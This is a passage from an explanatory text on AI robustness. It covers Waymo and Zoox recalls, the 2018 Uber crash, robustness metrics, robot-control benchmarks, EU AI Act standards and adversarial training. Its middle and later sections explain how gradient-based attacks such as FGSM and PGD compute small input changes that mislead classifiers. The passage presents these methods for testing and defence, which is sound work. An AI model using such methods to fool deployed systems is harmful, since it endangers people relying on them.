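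On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and proceeded at reduced speed. A car can lose control in deep water even at low speed, so this response was safe only if the water was shallow enough to cross.

Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain. From the same day, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. This reduces the number of floods a car meets but doesn't change how it responds to them. A month later, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, according to SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from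 freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes the pause to robotaxis entering flooded streets, so the restrictions had evidently not kept every car out of floodwater.

In the recall over hand signals, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a Waymo had a collision after it followed an officer's directions and something then blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less authoritative source, gives more detail from the filing. The officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. On this account, the car read the signal correctly but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of view, when a human driver would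 normally assume that the instruction still applied.

### When the software missed the condition

Construction zones on freeways involved both kinds of failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, where its cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into construction zones. The road authorities had planned these closures, so the cars could in principle have had them on their maps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" had given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. Waymo didn't specify the other hazards or how many cars each reason applied to.

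If a car fails to recognise a closed lane, developers can collect more pictures of closures and retrain the model. That won't help if the car recognises the cones but treats them as the lesser danger, in which case developers have to revise how it ranks hazards. Waymo made both changes. It also made its cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, added planned closures to its operations, and gave remote staff more ability to assist a car that enters one.

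Freeway service resumed on 25 June. Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None caused a collision or injury. On 5 November three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, a manoeuvre known as a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all lanes so that nobody can overtake, which clears the road ahead for work such as removing debris. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before he moved to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police when he first encountered one.

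California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. According to CBS News, the department said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, as Potter (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

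Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has had the same problem as Waymo. In July 2026 it recalled more than a hundred vehicles that failed to identify smoke, after one of them drove into an active emergency. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* mentions both companies' cases.

### Known categories and untried combinations

Waymo's engineers knew about almost every category in the table. The software had a rule for school buses and could detect flood water. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo wrote that it had identified chains and gates as an area for improvement before the regulator asked about them. When freeway service began in November 2025, seven months before the recall over construction zones, one of the company's engineering directors said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi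 company Waymo will take to freeways*).

A checklist of categories would therefore not have prevented these failures. Developers seem to have missed particular combinations, such as a stopped school bus and a new prediction that the car was in its way, or an officer's signal and a passing vehicle that hid the officer. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes another example, the incident that prompted the agency's school-bus investigation. A Waymo approached a stopped bus from a side street on the bus's right, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. The stop arm was on the far side of the bus. A developer could test hundreds of encounters on a straight road without producing this view.

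A weakness of this diagnosis is that any failure looks like a new combination if it is described in enough detail. The filings also don't list what Waymo had tested, so nobody outside the company can confirm that a given combination was unconsidered. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways and that the service wasn't ready. The dates give this some support. Robotaxis entered construction zones five times on one day in Phoenix and seven times on one day near San Francisco, which doesn't look like a rare coincidence. On the gates, NHTSA referred to "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. Some of these conditions were probably common situations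 that the software handled badly.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Like the Waymo that lost sight of the officer, the car stopped using information it had already collected. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was moving into the car's path.

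The safety driver was supposed to catch errors caused by omissions in the design, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the fatal crash, and it also criticised Uber's weak procedures for assessing risk.

Unforeseen conditions can also make a system less useful without making it dangerous. Google built a model that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and tried it in 11 clinics in Thailand. Beede and colleagues observed the trial and described it in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). The model had matched specialists on good images. But most of the clinics had no room they could darken, and photographs are poor when pupils stay small in bright light. The system rejected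 about a fifth of the images as unfit to grade.

Nurses then had to refer those patients to a specialist, which sometimes meant a long journey. The system gave no diagnosis when it detected conditions beyond its application boundary, as a cautious designer would want, but it was still unreliable at its task of giving patients a result the same day. The nurses had worked in those rooms for years and already knew about the lighting, so a visit to a few clinics could have revealed the problem before the trial.

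### What crash rates reveal about rare situations

Despite these failures, the overall safety record is good. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury, according to Potter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found about 65% fewer crashes of all kinds in 2025, as Engadget reports. The figures differ partly because they cover different kinds of crashes, and a car can reduce serious crashes more than minor ones. NPR also mentions analyses by the website *Ars Technica* and the newsletter *Understanding AI* that support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), shows Waymo's crash rate per million miles falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the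 company added cars.

Other companies' robotaxis may not match Waymo's record. Tesla's had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin, according to Engadget. Waymo itself had reported more than 170 million miles by June 2026, which is plenty for comparing injuries but still short of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to compare fatalities.

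Like the average loss in training, an average crash rate can hide a rare failure. Let $s$ be the share of miles that a car drives in a rare situation, $r_1$ its crash rate there and $r_0$ its crash rate everywhere else, with the human rate set to 1 throughout. The overall rate is

$$R = (1-s)\,r_0 + s\,r_1$$

Suppose the car has 90% fewer crashes than a human in ordinary traffic, so $r_0 = 0.1$, but 100 times as many in a situation that makes up one mile in 10,000. Then

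$$R = 0.9999 \times 0.1 + 0.0001 \times 100 \approx 0.11$$

The company could truthfully report 89% fewer crashes instead of 90%. Passengers would still be much safer overall than with a human driver, and overall safety is the right measure for choosing between the two. But nobody could infer from the 89% that the dangerous situation exists.

The result also depends on the mix of miles, just as the accuracy of Wiesbrock's classifier depended on the mix of cats and dogs. If the company opens service on new roads where the rare situation is ten times as common, $s$ rises to 0.001 and $R$ to about 0.20, so the crash rate nearly doubles with the same software. Waymo's move onto freeways was a change of this kind, and most of the miles in its overall average still come from before that move.

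Many of the failures in the recalls don't appear in crash rates. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, and it says the closed-lane incidents caused none either. Blad reports that in January 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer said the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the rule conflict over about seven weeks amount to at most about one per 1,200 encounters. The true rate of violations was higher, since cars also passed buses without being cited. A driver who passes a stopped bus usually hits nobody because no child is in the way, so the fault doesn't affect the crash rate until it injures a child. Comparing the cars with human drivers requires the rate at which each passes stopped buses. Waymo's safety board looked at such data for human drivers before it decided on the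 recall, but the filing doesn't include the numbers.

A self-driving car can also respond well to danger and still crash. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo struck her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that its car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that in its model an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the crash counts against the car in the statistics even though the car probably reduced the harm. But the model is Waymo's own, and a more cautious driver might have been going slower before the child appeared. Blad reports that NHTSA is also investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time.

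The cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, so a scene that misleads one of them is likely to mislead the next, as on the day when seven Waymos entered construction lanes around San Francisco. Human drivers who come to the same confusing row of cones decide independently, and most will probably get it right. Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo installed its school-bus update on all 3,067 cars in 12 days, which is too little time to retrain that many human drivers.

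## How is sensitivity to small input changes measured?

The systems in a fleet share the same weaknesses, so engineers prefer to measure them before release. Steimers and Schneider require that results stay reliable when input parameters change slightly. To test this, engineers first have to decide what counts as a slight change and as a reliable result.

### Local robustness at a single input

Let $F$ be a classifier, $x$ an input and $d(x, x')$ the distance between $x$ and a changed input $x'$. The classifier is locally robust at $x$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if

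$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

This formula requires only that the answer stays the same. Software that outputs "no person" for every picture satisfies it for any $\varepsilon$, but would let the robot arm hit people. A tester therefore also has to check that $F(x)$ is correct.

Some systems give a number instead of a label. Suppose the software sets the speed of the arm, $f(x)$, as a percentage of the maximum. A reasonable requirement is that a small change in the picture causes only a small change in speed:

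$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le L \, d(x, x') \le L\varepsilon$$

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ for which the first inequality always holds. If $L$ is 3 percentage points per colour level, and no colour value changes by more than 2 levels, the speed changes by at most 6 percentage points.

### How large is a change?

The change in the $i$-th colour value is $\delta_i = x'_i - x_i$. Researchers commonly measure the size of the whole change by the largest single change, the Euclidean distance, or the number of values that changed.

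$$\max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \ne 0$$

The table applies them to the factory camera's 921,600 colour values. The sizes of the changes are made up but plausible.

| Change to the picture | Largest change | Euclidean distance | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain: every value changes by 2 | 2 | 1,920 | 921,600 |
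| One dead pixel: 3 values change by 200 | 200 | 346 | 3 |
| A nudge to the camera: 46,080 values along edges change by 100 | 100 | 21,466 | 46,080 |
| A white jacket: 30,000 values change by 150 | 150 | 25,981 | 30,000 |

The dead pixel is a hundred times as big as the grain when measured by the largest change to any value, but less than a fifth as big when measured by Euclidean distance. A guarantee for changes of up to 2 levels per value covers only the first row, so it excludes a nudged camera, even though that is an ordinary event in a factory.

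For text, testers can count the characters or words that differ. When a camera moves or a lamp's brightness changes, it often makes more sense to measure the physical change in the hall, in degrees, centimetres or lux, regardless of how much the pixels change.

### Decisions near a threshold

No useful classifier can be locally robust everywhere. Suppose the software stops the arm for a picture with a worker but not for one of the empty hall. Changing one colour value at a time, by one level at a time, turns the first picture into the second in at most 235 million steps. The decision must change at some step, and the pictures before and after that step differ by only one level in one colour value.

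If the output has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the arm stops above the threshold $t$, the decision at $x$ is safe from every change smaller than

$$\frac{|f(x) - t|}{L}$$

If the output is 0.9, the threshold is 0.5 and $L = 0.1$ per colour level, the decision holds as long as each value changes by less than 4 levels. If the output is 0.52, the formula guarantees the decision only for changes of less than 0.2 levels, which is smaller than any possible change to a digital picture. The real safe distance may be larger, because $L$ is the model's steepest slope across all inputs and the model may be less steep near this picture.

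Designers can't remove the flip, but they can influence where it happens. A low threshold moves it towards pictures in which the software detects hardly any sign of a person, where an unnecessary stop only wastes time. A stability requirement therefore has to specify which inputs it covers, such as pictures in which at least half of a worker is visible.

### Why models with many inputs can be so sensitive

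Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Each input is scaled from 0 to 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The model outputs "person" when $s$ is above zero.

Now change every input by 0.02, which is about 5 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. In the worst case, each input with a positive weight goes down and each input with a negative weight goes up. All the small effects then point the same way:

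$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2$$

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.02$$

In the worst case, a score of 1 would fall to −1, and the system would no longer report the worker. Random grain of the same strength would leave the score between about 0.95 and 1.05 nearly every time. The worst change moves the score 100 times as far as a typical random one, and in general this ratio is the square root of the number of inputs. For the factory camera, the ratio would be 960.

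The weights matter as much as the number of inputs. A model that averages 10,000 inputs gives each a weight of 0.0001, so the same worst-case change shifts its output by only 0.02. But an average isn't enough to distinguish a worker from a grey panel. To do that, a model has to respond to fine differences between pixels, and an attacker can exploit those responses.

This example is a simplified version of an explanation from the early research. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too small for people to notice could make image classifiers give wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that this happens because networks behave almost like weighted sums over short distances. They also gave a quick way to find a harmful change:

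$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x \, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x \ell$ lists how strongly the loss responds to each input value. The formula changes the picture to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the parameters to lower it. A real network is nonlinear, so one step may miss the change that raises the loss most, and later methods take many smaller steps.

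### Four kinds of change and how testers score them

Researchers measure sensitivity to several kinds of input change separately, each with its usual score, because the changes arise in different ways. For example, a factory camera produces random grain in its images, while an attacker calculates a pattern for one particular model.

| Kind of change | Example | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Grain from a warm sensor | Average accuracy over many random draws |
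| Natural corruption | Blur, fog, a typing error | Error for each type and strength |
| Worst-case perturbation | A pattern computed to mislead the model | Robust accuracy |
| Physical parameter | Camera angle, position of a lamp | Success rate at each setting, and the lowest of them |

Testers can also report the rate of changed answers, the share of perturbed inputs whose answer differs from the answer to the original. This needs no labels, so they can compute it on pictures from daily operation. But it misses cases where the system gives the same wrong answer to both the original and the perturbed input.

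The same software can have very different average and worst-case scores. Suppose it gets 95 of 100 test pictures right. The tester then makes ten noisy versions of each picture by adding random grain, and the software gets 900 of these 1,000 right, an average accuracy of 90%. Perhaps ten pictures fail in all ten versions and the other 90 never fail. Or perhaps five pictures fail every time and 50 others fail once each. In both cases the average is 90% and the noise changed 5% of the answers, but the worst-case score, the share of pictures the software gets right in all ten versions, is 90% in the first case and 45% in the second.

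The 45% deserves attention if the software decides from a single photograph. A video camera takes another picture a fraction of a second later, with different grain. Missing the same worker in every picture therefore does more harm than missing a worker once, which arguably makes the second case better for a video camera.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still handles correctly under the worst perturbation found. A better search can only lower this figure, so a high score is convincing only if the search was thorough. In the linear example, the harmful shift is 100 times the typical random one, so a tester could try random noise many times and wrongly conclude that the model is stable.

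For natural corruptions, the best-known score comes from ImageNet-C, a test that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and compression, to a standard collection of photographs at five strengths each. If $E_{s,c}$ is a model's error rate for corruption $c$ at strength $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

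and the overall score is the mean over the 15 corruptions. The denominator, the errors of a 2012 network called AlexNet, keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the mean. It also makes the score easy to misread. A corruption error of 40% means 40% as many errors as AlexNet made, and the model may still get most of the pictures right.

### Robot-control models in changed scenes

Some of the most detailed recent measurements are of vision-language-action models that control robot arms. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output a series of movements. Developers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer, and many models complete more than 95% of the tasks.

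Fei, Wang and colleagues (*LIBERO-Plus*, 2025) changed one of seven things at a time: the camera, the arm's starting position, the lighting, the background, the image noise, the layout of objects or the wording of the instruction. They generated 14,000 variants of 40 tasks and removed those that all or most of their models solved, leaving 10,030. Ma, Chen and colleagues (*RoboSeed*, 2026) later trained a version of another model, ABot-M0, on the standard tasks and tested it once on every variant. *ΔWAM* (2026), which introduces a competing model, lists results for several more models, including π0.5.

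The figures are success rates in per cent. The first results column covers the standard tasks, and the others cover the changed tasks.

| Model | Source | Standard | Camera | Starting position | Lighting | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Fei and colleagues | 76.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.6 |
| UniVLA | Fei and colleagues | 95.2 | 1.8 | 46.2 | 69.0 | 42.9 |
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 53.6 |
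| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 69.6 |
| ABot-M0 | Ma and colleagues | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 80.0 |
| π0.5 | *ΔWAM* | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 96.9 | 85.7 |

UniVLA, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT score within three points of one another on the standard tasks, but their scores span almost 27 points on the changed ones. A developer who saw only the standard scores would have no reason to expect OpenVLA-OFT to be more stable than UniVLA. The best models have also improved considerably since the first tests, so scores no longer fall to a few per cent for every model.

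Only some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are small. The mildest ones rotate the camera by 2° in place. Others move it up to 75° around the scene or double its distance, which are large changes by any pixel measure. The starting joint positions change by 0.1 to 0.5, or about 6° to 29° if the unit is radians. Removing the easy variants also lowers the scores, though probably not by much. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under camera changes fell from 59.7% to 56.4% after the removal.

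The position of the cameras explains part of the pattern. OpenVLA-OFT uses one camera that overlooks the scene and another on the robot's wrist. A version without the wrist camera scored only 10.4% when the overview camera moved. With the overview camera blacked out, three models that kept the wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of tasks. These models were therefore stable under new lighting partly because the change hardly affected the wrist camera.

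Total scores don't show when two models have opposite weaknesses. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces a model that loses only 0.5 to 1.6 points under new lighting, backgrounds and image noise, but succeeds in just 9.8% of tasks when the camera moves. The model in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reaches 94.1% under camera changes and is weakest when the background or the starting position changes. Each model's own developers reported its figures.

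Repeated measurements don't always agree. *ΔWAM* lists two results for π0, 53.6% originally and 69.4% in a rerun. For camera changes alone, the score rises from 13.8% to 61.0%. The benchmark is the same, so the difference must come from the trained version or from how the test was run. For ABot-M0, *ΔWAM* lists a total of 80.5%, very close to the 80.0% that Ma and colleagues measured with their version, but the camera score is five points lower and the starting-position score seven points higher. With about 1,600 variants per category and one run of each, chance alone explains only two or three points.

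A reader also needs to know whether the model was trained on the kinds of changes used in the test. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports that training on the LIBERO-Plus training set raised its model's success under camera changes from 58.1% to 95.4%. That is useful if the factory expects its cameras to move, but the 95.4% figure no longer measures how the model handles a change it hasn't been trained on.

### Strength, delay and combined changes

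A single score for "blur" can combine results from blurs of very different strengths, so *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested each change at three fixed strengths. It ran seven models on the same 40 tasks with 22 kinds of change, including some that affect the robot's measurements of its own position or the commands to its motors. Each model completed 13,200 runs with changes and 200 without. The models' success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without changes and fell to between 40% and 63% with them.

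π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate when motion blur smeared the picture over 5 pixels, the mildest setting, but only 36% at 9 pixels and less than 1% at 15 pixels. Another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three strengths. Testing only the mildest blur would have missed this difference.

Other failures occurred without any build-up. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to almost nothing, while five of the seven models kept 60% to 73% of theirs. When motor commands were delayed by five time steps, every model kept only 16% to 45% of its success. The delay doesn't change the images at first, so a robustness test that covers only images would miss this weakness.

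Chen and colleagues report both the points a model loses and the share of its success it keeps, and the two measures can rank models differently. AVA-VLA falls from 95.0% to 49.7% and UniVLA from 79.0% to 39.7%, so AVA-VLA loses more points but keeps a larger share of its success. UniVLA's starting figure should be treated with caution, since the same model family scored 95.2% on the standard tasks in Fei and colleagues' tests. Chen and colleagues gave all the models the same step limit and control rhythm, which may not suit every model. Each model also had only 200 runs per setting, so a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about seven points either way.

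These tests change one thing at a time, but a real hall can be dim and dusty and have a displaced camera all at once. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs for each pair. If one change leaves half of the successes and another leaves four fifths, the two together would leave 40% if their effects were independent. Performance under pairs of changes was consistently worse than this calculation predicts. Separate scores are therefore likely to overestimate performance under combined changes, at least for this model.

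All of these figures come from simulators. ΔWAM includes a small trial on a real two-armed robot, in which π0.5 scored 0.73 out of 1 at moving ingredients under normal conditions, 0.53 in red light, 0.10 in green light, and 0.10 with a new tabletop background. Scores also fell in the simulations, but each score in this trial is based on three attempts, and the people who ran it were promoting a different model.

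### What stays stable, and under which changes?

Rewording the instructions in LIBERO-Plus harmed performance comparatively little. Fei and colleagues then deleted the instructions altogether, and on one group of tasks OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as it had with them. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, models usually still fetched the original object, and success dropped to nearly zero. The output was stable under rewording because the words had little influence on it. A classifier that always answers "no person" is stable for a similar reason, and a tester can detect this problem only by also making changes that ought to alter the output.

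In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) propose that every claim of robustness should answer two questions: robustness of what, and robustness to what? The first question concerns the measure of performance. For the robot arm, the important measure is recall, the share of pictures containing a person in which the software reports one. If a smeared lens makes the software report a person in every picture, recall is 100%, but the factory stands still. Overall accuracy would reveal the problem, but under that measure many false stops would outweigh one missed worker.

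Similar systems can be tested for sensitivity to different kinds of change. Tamponi and colleagues compare two image classifiers for diagnosing disease. Researchers tested the kidney cancer classifier against six methods of computing harmful perturbations. They trained the tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both tests compare the same measure of performance before and after the change, but passing the first is little evidence that a model would pass the second.

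Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. As Tamponi and colleagues point out, it sets no metric or threshold, and it acknowledges that suitable benchmarks and measurement methods are still missing. The lack of a set metric and threshold is partly deliberate. The law covers both exam grading and medical devices, and no single $\varepsilon$ could suit both, so the legislators left the details to technical standards. Companies don't have to follow these harmonised standards, but if they do, their systems are legally presumed to comply.

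The standards haven't supplied much detail either. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote in 2025, the European standards bodies had adopted only one international document on robustness, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an overview of ways to assess neural networks. Like Steimers and Schneider, it defines robustness as keeping up performance under any circumstances, which is too broad to test. It sorts the methods into statistical tests, mathematical proofs and empirical trials, but doesn't specify which a manufacturer should use or what result is good enough. A second part covers formal methods, and a planned third part is expected to deal with worst-case perturbations and distribution shift. The European bodies were due to deliver their standards for the Act by 30 April 2025, and later expected to finish in early 2026.

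Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to point to specific ones for each field, along with a shared, regularly updated collection of tests. The Commission's research centre prefers a small number of general standards, with additions for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. General standards are easier to write and maintain, and a separate rulebook for every industry could take years. But a manufacturer with only a general standard has to choose its own perturbations and pass mark, and it has an obvious interest in choosing a test that its product will pass.

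In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) consider it impractical to measure a system's overall robustness, but feasible to measure its resistance to specific, well-defined conditions. For a driverless regional train, these include fog and heavy rain, which a vehicle inside a factory never encounters. The researchers break each concern down until they reach a requirement that is either met or not.

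For the factory camera, such a requirement might read: "With motion blur of up to 9 pixels and light between 300 and 1,000 lux, the software misses at most one in 1,000 pictures of a standing or crouching worker who is at least half visible." An inspector can test whether the software meets this requirement and see which conditions it omits, such as steam or a blocked lens. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold for one component can still create false confidence in the whole system, since an arm that stops too slowly is unsafe even if the software passes every test.

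## Can training make outputs stable under small changes?

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the collected pictures. That average doesn't measure how the model handles slightly altered pictures, so a model can score well and still miss a worker after a change of two colour levels. The obvious remedy is to train on altered pictures too. Developers can choose the most harmful alterations an algorithm can find, or random ones that resemble what the camera will encounter.

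### Training on the worst change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the first approach, adversarial training, as a single formula. For $n$ training pictures it reads

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i)$$

The inner maximum is the loss after the worst allowed change to picture $x_i$, where no colour value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer minimum chooses the parameters that make these worst losses small on average. If every one of them is close to zero, no allowed change to any training picture can fool the model. But nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large neural network in reasonable time, so developers estimate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

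1. Add a random change of at most $\varepsilon$ to every colour value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or outside the range 0 to 255. Return to step 2.

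In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back (the "projection"), one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big)$$

Mądry and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 8$ levels, $\alpha = 2$ and seven rounds. If one colour value starts 3 levels below the original and raising it always raises the loss, its difference from the original goes from −3 to −1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and then 9, which the projection cuts to 8. It stays at 8 in the seventh round. In a real network the gradient can change sign between rounds, and the value then moves in the opposite direction. The single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues can't change direction because it computes the gradient only once.

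The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture. The next time it reaches the same picture, it computes a new change, because the old one may no longer cause the updated model to make errors. Computing these changes greatly increases the computation needed for training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that with ten PGD steps, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation.

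PGD could miss the worst change, so Mądry and colleagues checked by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The final losses for each picture were close together, with no outliers, so more restarts would probably not have found anything much worse. They acknowledged that isolated worse points could still exist.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. With ordinary training, their network classified 95.2% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. Adversarial training lowered this to 87.3%, but the network still classified 45.8% correctly after a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels.

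Searches that use less computation can fail badly. When Mądry and colleagues trained with single-step changes of this size, the network learned to handle that narrow set of changes but had no resistance to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained with single-step changes at 16 levels had a clean accuracy of 74.6% and a robust accuracy of zero. Network size also matters. Small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD gave the same answer for every picture, so their outputs were stable but useless.

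Training for too long can also undo some of the benefit. In one run in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), robust accuracy on test pictures rose sharply when the algorithm reduced the size of its parameter updates at round 100, then declined as training continued. Developers therefore need to track robust accuracy on pictures outside the training set, and either stop training before it falls or collect more data.

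### A model whose worst change has a formula

PGD is unnecessary for logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The label $z$ is $1$ for a picture with a person and $-1$ for one without. The margin is $m = z\,(\sum_j w_j x_j + b)$, where $b$ is a constant. It is positive when the model is right, and the cross-entropy loss equals $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$.

A change $\delta$ shifts the margin by $z \sum_j w_j \delta_j$. This shift is most harmful when every $\delta_j$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the sign that makes its own term negative. The margin then falls by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so the inner maximum is

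$$\max_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon} \ell = \ln\!\Big(1 + e^{-\left(m \,-\, \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|\right)}\Big)$$

In the earlier weighted-sum example, the worst change lowers the score from 1 to −1, which raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31.

The formula also indicates that adversarial training makes such a model more stable by giving up useful information. Suppose one input is on average 0.01 above its midpoint when a person is present and 0.01 below it otherwise. Each unit of weight on this input adds 0.01 to the average margin, but a worst-case change subtracts 0.02. Training will therefore tend to push the weight towards zero, even though thousands of such faint inputs together might have identified nearly every worker.

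### Adding a penalty for changed answers

Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of unchanged pictures that it gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across the decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' network had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5%, assuming that PGD found every harmful change.

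Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, has a term in the loss for each part:

$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero when they are identical. Suppose a picture contains a person, and the output is 0.9 for the original and 0.6 after the worst change. The first term is 0.11, and the divergence is

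$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23$$

With $\beta = 1$ the total loss is 0.33, and with $\beta = 5$, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, it is 1.24, nearly all from the penalty. Developers choose $\beta$ according to how much accuracy they will give up for stability. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, while at a very high value the easiest way to lower the loss is to give nearly the same output for every picture.

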